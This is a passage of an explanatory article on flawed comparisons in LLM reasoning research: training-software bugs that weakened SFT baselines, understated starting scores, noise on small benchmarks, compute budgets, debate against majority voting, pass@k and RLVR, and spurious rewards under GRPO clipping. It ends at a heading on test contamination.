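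Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model whose pretraining emphasised mathematics. LUFFY averaged 50.1 on six mathematics tests, against 45.5 for reinforcement learning alone, 44.1 for SFT alone and 48.2 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. On three tests of science and general knowledge, LUFFY led the two-stage method by much more (57.8 against 44.8). They concluded that SFT had led the model to imitate superficially, while LUFFY led it to imitate selectively.

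Other groups used the same 46,000 or so training problems but blended the two signals differently. ReLIFT alternates between SFT and reinforcement learning, and SRFT adds the two losses together in every batch. Prefix-RFT has the model continue the opening of an expert solution. HPT switches to SFT when all the model's attempts fail. Each method's developers reported that it beat the standard approach.

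### Two faults in the training software

In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of this advantage to faults in the software used to train the SFT baselines.

The more damaging fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. A batch of examples often doesn't fit into a graphics processor's memory, so the software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and updates the model once. To save more memory, DeepSpeed can keep the optimiser, the part that computes the update, on the computer's main processor. In that mode, it copied only the first micro-batch's gradients to the main processor. It added up the others correctly on the graphics processor but never passed them to the optimiser. With four micro-batches, each update would use only a quarter of the batch, although training didn't crash and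 the model still learned.

DeepSpeed's developers had introduced the fault in September 2024 with *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, a change meant to repair the adding-up of gradients. According to the note on the 2026 repair, *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, someone had already pointed out the problem in a comment on the earlier change. The developers later repaired a related fault that silently discarded all but the last gradient when a program computed several before each update (*Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step*).

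Limozin and colleagues found the other fault in OpenRLHF, a training framework that can run on top of DeepSpeed. The SFT loss should be an average over all the answer tokens in a batch. OpenRLHF instead averaged the loss within each part of the batch and then averaged the results. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* illustrates the mistake with a batch of 16 tokens, 10 in one part and 6 in the other. Each token should count for 1/16 of the loss, or 6.25%. With the faulty method, each token in the first part counts for 5% and each token in the second for 8.3%, so tokens in parts with fewer tokens get too much weight. The same code does no harm in pretraining, where developers pack text so that every part has the same number of tokens.

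Yan and colleagues trained their SFT baseline with OpenRLHF and DeepSpeed, but trained LUFFY with verl, which does not use DeepSpeed. The optimiser fault could therefore weaken only the baseline. The averaging fault could also have affected LUFFY, because early versions of verl had it too. Limozin and colleagues corrected that fault in their reruns of LUFFY and ReLIFT.

To measure the damage, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by SFT with every combination of the two repairs. The table gives the average score on five mathematics tests and one general test, over three runs.

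| | Averaging fault present | Averaging fault repaired |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimiser fault present** | 48.3 | 49.1 |
| **Optimiser fault repaired** | 53.4 | 54.0 |

Together the repairs added 5.7 points. Repairing the optimiser added 5.1 points when the averaging fault was still present and 4.9 when it was not. Repairing the averaging added 0.8 points when the optimiser fault was still present and 0.6 when it was not. Taking the mean over the two orders of repair, the optimiser fault accounted for 5.0 points, or 88% of the total, and the averaging fault for 0.7 points, or 12%. The smaller share is uncertain, because scores for some configurations varied between runs with a standard deviation of almost a point. As a check, Limozin and colleagues trained the same baseline in verl, which shares no optimiser code with DeepSpeed, and it scored 53.8.

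The faults account for only part of the original baseline's weakness. The SFT scores that Yan and colleagues published average 44.4 on the same six tests, almost four points below the score that Limozin and colleagues got with both faults present. One possible reason is that a run on fewer processors may need more micro-batches and so lose more of each batch.

### The corrected comparison

With SFT working properly, the ranking on mathematics reversed. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

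| Method | Six mathematics tests | Three other tests | Origin of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | **57.0** | 59.9 | three new runs |
| SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 | three new runs |
| SRFT | 53.2 | **62.5** | its developers |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | its developers |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | its developers |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | its developers |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | one new run |
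| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | one new run |

On mathematics, the two-stage method beat the best mixed-policy method by 3.8 points, and even SFT alone beat LUFFY. The two-stage method also scored 59.9 on the other tests, where Yan and colleagues had measured 44.8. That low score had been most of their evidence that SFT leaves a model with superficial habits.

SRFT remains ahead by 2.6 points on the tests outside mathematics. Its reported advantage over SFT came partly from the poorly tuned baseline described earlier, not from faulty software. Limozin and colleagues got an SFT baseline of 48.3 with SRFT's settings and 53.8 with the settings that LUFFY's developers had used, which cut SRFT's lead over SFT on those six tests from 7.6 points to 2.1. SRFT's scores are hard to check. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot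 Guidance*, wanted to compare SRFT with their blended method, FEST, but SRFT's code was not public and a version in HPT's code did not work, so they had to test a released checkpoint.

The differences were much larger on Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model trained on little mathematics. The two-stage method averaged 43.7 on five tests, compared with 21.5 for HPT, the best rival. The 22.2-point gap probably overstates the two-stage method's advantage. The scores for HPT, SRFT and Prefix-RFT come from their own papers, which used a simpler prompt because Llama had seemed unable to follow the full one. After SFT that worked properly, Llama followed the full prompt without trouble.

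Limozin and colleagues explain the result by how often the model earns a reward. When reinforcement learning began after SFT, Llama already solved about 60% of its training problems, so it received a useful signal at once. LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never passed 30%. This explanation fits the results, but it has the same form as the old one. Starting a mixed-policy method from a good SFT model would help test it. If that method then caught up with the two-stage method, the starting point would be the likely cause of the gap. None of the mixed-policy papers included this test, and Limozin and colleagues accept that a mixed-policy stage might add something after proper SFT.

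The run behind the headline score also used more computing than LUFFY. Limozin and colleagues estimate $6.65 \times 10^{19}$ operations for LUFFY, and the same formula gives roughly $14 \times 10^{19}$ for their full run of 500 reinforcement learning steps. But a version with only 50 steps used $3.63 \times 10^{19}$ and still averaged 55.6 on mathematics, so extra computing does not explain the lead.

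The single runs of LUFFY and ReLIFT are weaker evidence than the three runs of the baseline. LUFFY scored 3.8 points lower in the rerun than its developers had reported, possibly because something in the new set-up did not suit it. The conclusion does not depend on this difference, since the two-stage method also beat the published score. The training details of the SFT baselines for ReLIFT and HPT are not public, so the claim that the same faults affected them is an inference.

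The developers of the criticised methods do not appear to have replied publicly. DeepSpeed's maintainers accepted the repair, which confirms that the optimiser fault was real. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had also found that SFT followed by reinforcement learning beats a blend of the two. All of these comparisons apply to cases where worked solutions are plentiful. Blending may still be better when few are available, as with FEST, which needs only 128.

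### Understated starting scores

Many reinforcement learning papers report a model's gain over its score before training. Any error in that starting score changes the reported gain by the same amount.

Published starting scores for the same model, before any further training, can differ by more than 20 percentage points. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Yan and colleagues list Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 43.6%. *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper on reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards, reported about 49%. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured 64.3% after choosing suitable settings for each model.

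The prompt can make a model's starting score wrong. A chat template is the fixed text that marks where the user's question ends and the model's answer begins. Instruction-tuned models depend on it, but a base model may do better without it, so giving both models the same prompt can put one at a disadvantage. The parser, the program that finds the final answer in the model's text, can also make the starting score wrong. Suppose a model solves 64 problems out of 100 but writes a quarter of its correct answers in a form that the parser misses, so it scores 48%. Reinforcement learning with the same parser rewards only answers in the expected form, so the model soon adopts that form and its score rises to 64%, even though it solves no more problems than before.

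In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared papers with scores from the models' developers or from Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers' starting scores were much too low. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained model does under a standard evaluation.

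Their first example was *Spurious Rewards*, which reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, nearly as much as the 28.8 points from rewarding correct answers. If the untrained model's score is taken as 64.3% instead of 49%, the gains shrink to about 6 and 14 points. Rewarding only the correct answer format had raised the score by 16.4 points, which also suggests that much of the improvement was in formatting. Baobao Algorithm Notes' summary of the critique, *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, lists other causes, such as sampling at a temperature close to zero. For one of the seven papers, switching to the customary answer format put the untrained model ahead of the trained one.

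This kind of subtraction can also mislead, because it takes the score before training from one evaluation and the score after training from another. If the better evaluation would have raised both scores equally, the originally reported gain was correct. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rerun the trained models, so they showed that the papers' evidence was insufficient, but not that the methods have no effect.

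Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated trained and untrained models in the same way, using a different set of models. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by reinforcement learning scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, at least 12 points above the untrained model. Training did help these models, though the instruction-tuned version from Qwen's own developers scored 82.9%. Even gains measured this carefully don't show that reasoning improved, since a model may also have learned to stop rambling or to finish within the length limit. Showing the untrained model a few worked examples in the prompt is an easy way to check for this, because it teaches the expected format without changing any weights.

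### Chance variation on small tests

A fair measurement can still mislead when the test is short. Researchers often use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with 30 questions a year. One question is worth 3.3 points. If the questions are a random sample of similar ones and a model gets a fraction $p$ of the $n$ questions right, the standard error of its score is

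$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{30}} \approx 0.089$$

for a score of 40%. The score is therefore uncertain by about 9 points in either direction, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 22% to 58%. Two models that each took a different test of this kind would need to be about 25 points apart before chance became an unlikely explanation.

This error comes partly from which questions are on the test and partly from which answers the model happens to sample. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the sampling part. If a model always solves 12 of the 30 questions and never solves the other 18, it scores 40% on every run, and all the error comes from the choice of questions. If it instead has a 40% chance of solving each question, all the error comes from sampling, and averaging ten runs reduces it from 9 percentage points to less than 3. When two models take the same test,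 the error from the choice of questions partly cancels in the comparison, because a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other.

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the variation caused by sampling by running nine models 20 times each with different seeds. The same model's scores on the 2024 AIME varied by up to 15 points. One model's average also differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters with different hardware. They recommend at least ten runs on tests of this size.

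Many reinforcement learning projects start from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters. This model averaged 28.7% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The difference in score between single runs of two equally good models of this kind would have a standard deviation of 6.8 points. A new method with no effect would therefore appear to raise the score by at least 7 points about 15% of the time.

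The developers of OpenRS, a set of models trained from this starting point, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. Over ten runs, the three OpenRS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on the 2024 AIME, none significantly above the starting model. DeepScaleR, another model with the same starting point, reached 37.0% and also improved on other tests. Some models that improved on the 2024 questions gained much less on the 2025 questions, but this difference may have causes other than chance, including contamination.

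A non-significant result does not show that a method has no effect. With one run per model, a real gain of 5 points on this test would usually not reach significance. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs of the same model can lead to different conclusions.

Repeated evaluation of one trained model also cannot show how much its score depended on luck in training, because only the model's answers vary between runs. Measuring that luck requires training again with different seeds. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), models trained with GRPO on the same easy problems scored from 70.0% to 77.7% depending on the seed. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a study of AI agents that train language models, reports standard deviations across three training seeds of mostly 1 to 3 points, but 6.9 on programming. Limozin and colleagues repeated both training stages with each seed,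 and their average mathematics score varied by only 0.3 points, so luck in their own runs is unlikely to explain a lead of 3.8 points.

Running several seeds can still understate the variation if the runs share something that also varies by chance. *Is it RL or Data?* also compared mixed problems with easy ones for SFT on a model's own correct solutions, and training on the mixed problems scored 3.7 points higher. The runs with different seeds all used solutions from a single round of sampling, so their spread didn't include the variation between rounds. The 3.7-point lead was also only somewhat larger than the differences between machines.

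## Compute budgets and what it means to compare methods equally

One method can outperform another only because it used more of some resource, even when both were tuned carefully, the software is correct and the result holds across repeated runs. Researchers therefore often compare methods "at equal budget". But every method uses several resources, and the others can still differ when one is equalised.

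### Five kinds of budget

| Budget | What it counts | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | arithmetic on the processors during training | how much human labelling each method uses |
| Gradient steps | updates to the model's weights | how many answers the model generates for each update |
| Labelled examples | human judgements or known solutions | how often training reuses them |
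| Samples when answering | answers drawn for each question | how long the answers are, and how much text the model reads first |
| KL divergence | how far training has moved the model from its start | what it cost to move it there |

A claim that methods had equal budgets is therefore incomplete without the unit of measurement, such as training steps or samples. For example, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms on the same 2,000 mathematics problems. At equal steps, DAPO scored highest on the training problems, at 31.4% against 28.6% for the next best algorithm. But DAPO needed three to six times as many samples per step as the others. When GRPO was trained for 300 steps instead of 150, its score rose from 26.1% to 33.6%, which is higher than DAPO's, and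 it still used fewer samples.

Counting labelled examples would not have revealed this, because all the runs used the same 2,000 problems. At 1,024 solutions per step, GRPO generated about 460,000 solutions to them in 450 steps. Methods can also be compared on other budgets, depending on the question. Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence, which does not count the compute used to generate the online answers. The 50-step run by Limozin and colleagues addressed only the concern about training operations.

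### Debate and self-correction against a majority vote

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for two or three rounds. Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that debate improved the answers OpenAI's GPT models gave to arithmetic and factual questions. In self-correction, a single model reviews its own answer and tries again. The usual explanation for the gains is that models catch each other's errors or their own.

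Both methods also produce more than one answer per question, while the baseline often produces only one, and extra answers can improve accuracy even if nothing catches errors. A majority vote, also called self-consistency, samples several answers independently and returns the most common one. If a model is right 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least five of nine attempts will be right 73% of the time. The vote is a natural control for debate because it keeps the extra answers but removes the exchange.

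Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran this control in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They repeated the debate experiment with its original prompts and three copies of GPT-3.5, but used all 1,319 GSM8K questions instead of the 100 that Du and colleagues had used.

| Answers per question | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote or debate) | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| 3 | 82.5% | not applicable |
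| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Du and colleagues had also compared debate with a vote, but their vote used only three answers. With nine answers each, the vote scores 5.2 points higher than debate, so in this comparison debate has no gain that error-catching could explain.

Some earlier work on self-correction used the known correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question. Without it, accuracy fell to 41.8% after two rounds. Random guessing would have produced most of the gain. With the same help, a model that started at 75.8% and picked at random among the remaining options would reach 87.9% after two guesses.

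In another case, the extra resource was a clearer instruction. Madaan and colleagues asked a model to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and reported that self-correction greatly increased the share of them it included. But their first prompt did not clearly require the model to use them all. When Huang and colleagues added that requirement, GPT-3.5's first attempts included 81.8% of the concepts, up from 53.0%, and self-correction then lowered the share to 75.1%.

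Those models are old, but later studies found much the same for debate. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared several forms of debate among five copies of a model with a vote over the copies' opening answers. Averaged over seven tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.0% alone, 69.9% with the best form of debate and 72.4% with the vote, which needed only five answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the vote led debate by 3.1 points, but the gap came from simple arithmetic, where debate did badly. On the other six tests, the two were within 0.2 points.

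Choi and colleagues explain such ties with a model in which an agent's belief works like a tally. Suppose the tally has $A$ counts, $a$ of them for the correct answer, so the agent answers correctly with probability $p = a/A$. It then adds one count for each answer it sees from $n$ agents with the same belief. On average $np$ of these answers are correct, so the expected new probability is

$$\frac{a + np}{A + n} = \frac{pA + np}{A + n} = p$$

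A theorem shows that if agents only count answers, debate can change an agent's mind but on average doesn't change the chance of a correct answer (a process called a martingale). Advocates of debate believe that agents also weigh the arguments. The theorem therefore explains how a tie could arise, but it can't show that arguments are useless.

Debating agents do correct one another, but a vote over the same number of answers works at least as well. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran debates with 23 open models and found nearly twice as many helpful changes of answer as harmful ones (7.6% against 4.0%). Yet three agents debating over three rounds averaged 84.4% on four tests, compared with 84.8% for a vote over nine answers and 80.4% for a single answer. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had recommended mixing different models. Ferreira and colleagues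 tried this with 80 three-model teams, and a vote among the same models still beat debate by about one point.

The comparison gave debate and voting the same number of answers and nearly the same number of generated tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many total tokens because the agents reread one another's answers. It also took 1.6 times as long. With the same total number of tokens, a vote could have used about 30 answers.

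Debate was also at a hidden disadvantage at first because some debates grew too long for the context window, the amount of text the model was set up to handle at once. The agents then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In one comparison, this made debate look 1.84 points worse than voting. With a larger window, the gap shrank to 0.06 points.

Counting reasoning tokens instead of answers gives a similar result. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and several kinds of team the same token budget for questions that require linking several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the debate team 38.0%. With 100 tokens, the debate team did better, 37.0% to 29.0%, but that budget left almost no room to reason. They also found that single calls to Google's Gemini models produced far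 less visible reasoning than the budget allowed, so requesting equal budgets does not guarantee equal use.

### The case for debate and refinement

Debate sometimes beats voting when both use the same number of answers. In *MADIAVE* (2025), a study of inferring unstated product attributes, two agents debating for five rounds reached 87.9%, compared with 86.7% for a vote over ten answers.

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a debate method that beat the vote on most tests. It starts from more varied answers and trains agents to state and use their confidence. Qwen2.5-7B reached 93.2% on GSM8K with this method, against 90.8% for the vote. But the method adds a round of reinforcement learning and generates about 30 answers per question, compared with five for the vote. As a control for the training, they left out the confidence reward, and Qwen's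 score fell to 89.3%. This supports their explanation for Qwen, but leaving out the reward made no difference to Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K.

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) presents a bigger challenge to voting. It compares voting with sequential refinement, in which each attempt builds on the previous ones. With equal limits on tokens, refinement won 43 of 45 comparisons, once by 76.7% to 30.0%. But each attempt was capped at 4,096 tokens. A hard competition problem can need more than that, and only refinement lets a model carry unfinished work into the next attempt. The result may therefore show that one long solution beats several truncated ones. A vote over fewer, longer attempts would test this.

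Self-correction also looks better on some newer models than it did in 2023. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Ministral-3-8B was tested on GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K, and scored 24.7% with a single answer, 48.3% with self-correction and 20.7% with debate. But self-correction uses more tokens than a single answer, so the gain alone does not show that the model found its errors. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that when reasoning models recheck their work, they mostly confirm the answer they already had.

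*Learning to Refine* (2025) uses a cleaner control, comparing a vote over several candidate answers with a new answer that the model writes after reading the same candidates. Rewriting tended to help more in models with at least 14 billion parameters, so results from small models may understate the benefit of an exchange.

Voting may also be a weaker control for reasoning models, because it works best when wrong answers differ from one another. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and found in all ten comparisons that reasoning made two wrong answers more likely to match. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) measures what a more elaborate method adds by counting the wrong majority votes it corrects separately from the correct ones it spoils.

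### Pass@k and whether RLVR adds abilities

The number of answers matters just as much when comparing a model before and after training. RLVR raised scores in mathematics and programming, and many people believed it did so by teaching models new ways of reasoning. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving the base model many attempts. They argued that if training had added abilities, the trained model should still solve more problems than the base model.

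Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. To estimate it, they sampled $n$ answers to each of $N$ problems, with $n \ge k$, and counted the number of correct answers $c_i$ for problem $i$:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, five picked at random are all wrong 22% of the time, so pass@5 for that problem is 78%.

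Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. It scores 5% with one attempt and 99% with a hundred, because the chance of a hundred failures in a row is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. Suppose a trained model has a 90% chance per attempt on 60% of the problems and never solves the others. It scores 54% with one attempt and 60% with a hundred. The trained model is far ahead at first, but the base model overtakes it at 18 attempts.

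Yue and colleagues found curves that crossed this way in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The table shows their GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, tested on 821 problems outside the training set.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Given many attempts at each problem on the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find solutions more reliably without adding reasoning abilities. Training on a stronger model's solutions increased the share of problems solved at every number of attempts.

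The decline at large $k$ was small early in training. At that point, three of the six algorithms compared scored slightly above the base model at pass@256 on the 821 problems, and all six did on MATH-500, though these differences amount to a handful of problems. Lower variety explains part of the later decline, since raising the trained model's sampling temperature recovered some of the loss. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. This resembles the runs by Kirk and colleagues in which a stronger penalty reduced variety.

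A more basic objection is that correct answers can come from wrong reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who made 1,024 random guesses per problem would get about 64% of the problems right. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that looked guessable and read the models' solutions to problems they rarely solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems the researchers could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The sample is tiny, but the curves also crossed in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

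Wen and colleagues replied in 2025 with a stricter measure that counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They used a language model to judge the reasoning and found that the trained model beat the base model on AIME at every number of attempts they tried. If the judge was reliable, lucky guesses explain much of the base model's advantage on that test, but they don't explain its advantage in programming.

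Another reply is that most training runs are too short. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues for the claim that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the base model. In Yue and colleagues' run, however, pass@256 fell with more training steps, so length cannot be the only factor.

The problems used for training also seem to matter. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that during RLVR the model learned to solve some but lost the ability to solve others. The total number it can solve can therefore fall even as it learns to solve new ones. When updates came only from problems on which all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two hard tests. Updates from problems with higher success rates could lower pass@256.

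The dispute also depends on what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that small improvements at each step multiply over a long solution. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 90%, it succeeds 12% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that it almost never solved before.

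Researchers still disagree about whether RLVR can give models new reasoning abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR changed models' outputs without reshaping how they internally represent errors in arithmetic reasoning, and *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* argues that gains in pass@1 come with worse results at larger $k$. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can. The evidence does show that a higher pass@1 is not enough to establish new abilities, but it does not rule out that RLVR can add them. Yue and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters and left open whether training on a larger scale would change the result.

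### Which budget suits which claim

Comparing models over many attempts per problem helps test what they can solve at all, but it is a poor guide to which model is more useful. Someone with a hundred answers and no way to check them can't tell which are correct. Choosing the most common answer won't help if the right one appears 5% of the time and some wrong answer appears more often. But if a program's tests or a proof checker can identify a correct answer, one among a hundred is enough. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that a model becomes less useful for this kind of search when it can no longer solve problems it used to solve only rarely, even if its pass@1 improves.

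Even with a checker, the comparison has to include how much compute training takes and how often people will use the model. The base model in the worked example needs 16 attempts per problem to match one attempt by the trained model. If training took as much compute as 1.5 million attempts, the 15 attempts saved on each problem would make up for it after 100,000 problems.

A test of why a method works should equalise the budget that the rival explanation depends on. If debate might work only because it produces more answers, the control needs the same number of answers. Deciding whether debate is worth buying requires comparing money and time. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) measured budgets in both queries and tokens because people pay for models in different ways. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) examines whether a cheap model with extra computation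 can match a single answer from a stronger model for the same price or less.

A fair test of the claim that online training learns more from the same human judgements compares methods using the same number of judgements. The extra answers that an online run generates count as part of the method, so they don't need to be equalised.

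## Contaminated benchmarks and results that hold for one model family

Comparing methods at equal budgets doesn't help if the score would have risen with any training signal. According to most explanations of why RLVR works, the model learns to reason better because the reward indicates which of its answers are correct. In 2025, researchers found that a popular family of models improved almost as much when a coin flip decided the rewards. Other groups have proposed and tested several explanations, but they still disagree about the cause.

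### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO. They varied only the rule that decides whether an answer earns a reward of 1 or 0. The table shows how much each rule raised accuracy on MATH-500, from a starting score of 49.4%.

| Reward | Answers that earn 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | those that match the known solution | 29.1 |
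| Majority vote | those that match the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | those that match a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | each answer with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Format | any that put a final answer in the required box | 13.8 |

As Chandak and colleagues pointed out about an earlier version of the results, a fairer starting score would make all these gains smaller, but random rewards would still raise the score.

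The same random rewards hardly helped Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, and made some worse. Correct rewards did help OLMo.

This undermines the common argument that a gain in score shows the reward signal works. Suppose a developer trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward based on the model's own confidence and it gains 20 points. To credit the confidence signal, the developer has to show that the gain shrinks when the reward carries no information. But a random reward, which is the control for this, gives 21.4 points. Shao and colleagues did a similar check on two published methods by running them on ten models. One method rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer, and the other trains on a single problem. Both worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on the others.

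Correct rewards still carry useful information. They raised MATH-500 scores by 7.7 points more than random rewards did, and the difference was clearer on newer questions. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended, correct rewards did clearly better than rewards that did not use correct answers, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Scores on these short tests are noisy, but the contrast was an early hint that the age of a test matters.

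### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already showed before training and showed more often afterwards. Before training, 65% of its answers to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it also wrote a predicted output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%, and accuracy rose with it.

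The two trends could have had a common cause, so Shao and colleagues changed the coding habit directly. They made each model begin its answer with a sentence saying it would use Python. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15 points. It lowered accuracy by 21.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 19.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose version. Using code therefore helps some models and harms others, which could explain why training that strengthens existing habits has such different effects across models.

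Shao and colleagues also tried to remove the habit of writing code by rewarding only answers that did not contain the word "python". The format reward then no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewarding incorrect answers still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before, although it helped less on harder tests. Training must therefore be able to strengthen other habits besides writing code. Shao and colleagues suggest that the model also learned to repeat itself less.

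A gain of this size doesn't require training. The same team reported in a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that a prompt unrelated to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over its default prompt. The model could evidently solve many more of the problems than it did with the default prompt.

### How clipping could turn noise into a signal

It is still unclear why random rewards would strengthen any habit. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it reinforces answers that score above the average and penalises those that score below it. If most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct, most of the penalised ones are too when rewards are random, and the two effects should cancel.

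Shao and colleagues propose that clipping, a safety limit in GRPO, prevents them from cancelling. The limit keeps one batch of answers from changing the model too much. Let $w$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and let $A$ be the answer's advantage, which is positive for above-average rewards and negative for below-average ones. For each token, GRPO maximises

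$$\min\big(wA,\; \text{clip}(w,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. With the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. The bias then arises as follows:

1. The model writes a batch of answers, and the training program uses the batch for several updates. At the first update $w$ is 1 for every token. Later it drifts away from 1.
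2. If a token's answer earned a positive advantage, training raises the token's probability until $w$ passes 1.2 and then stops. If the advantage was negative, training lowers the probability until $w$ falls below 0.8 and then stops.
3. Random rewards make positive and negative advantages equally likely. While $w$ is between the limits, the pushes up and down cancel on average. Above 1.2 only the downward pushes remain, and below 0.8 only the upward ones.
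4. A token that started at 2% can cross either limit, at 1.6% or 2.4%, and training then tends to push it back. A token that started at 90% would have to reach 108% to cross the upper limit, which is impossible. It can only cross the lower one, at 72%, so clipping can push it up but never down.

On average, clipping therefore favours tokens the model was already confident about. If the model usually begins a solution with code, random rewards should make it do so more often.

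To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the program, and in two other runs they changed the batch sizes so that each batch was used for only one update, which keeps $w$ at 1. Without clipping, neither accuracy nor the use of code rose reliably, but results varied a lot between seeds, and some runs improved considerably. In June 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work, but the abstract of the February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

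Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms under random rewards. With RLOO and REBEL, two simpler methods, the model's performance stayed flat, as expected. With GRPO and PPO, which both use clipping, it could rise or fall considerably. They also tested GRPO on a bandit problem, a simple choice between options that involves no language model. GRPO favoured the options that had been more likely at the start, while plain policy-gradient training did not. This supports the idea that GRPO is biased towards outputs that are already likely, but the mixed results on language models show that this bias doesn't reliably raise scores.

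### Evidence that Qwen had seen the test

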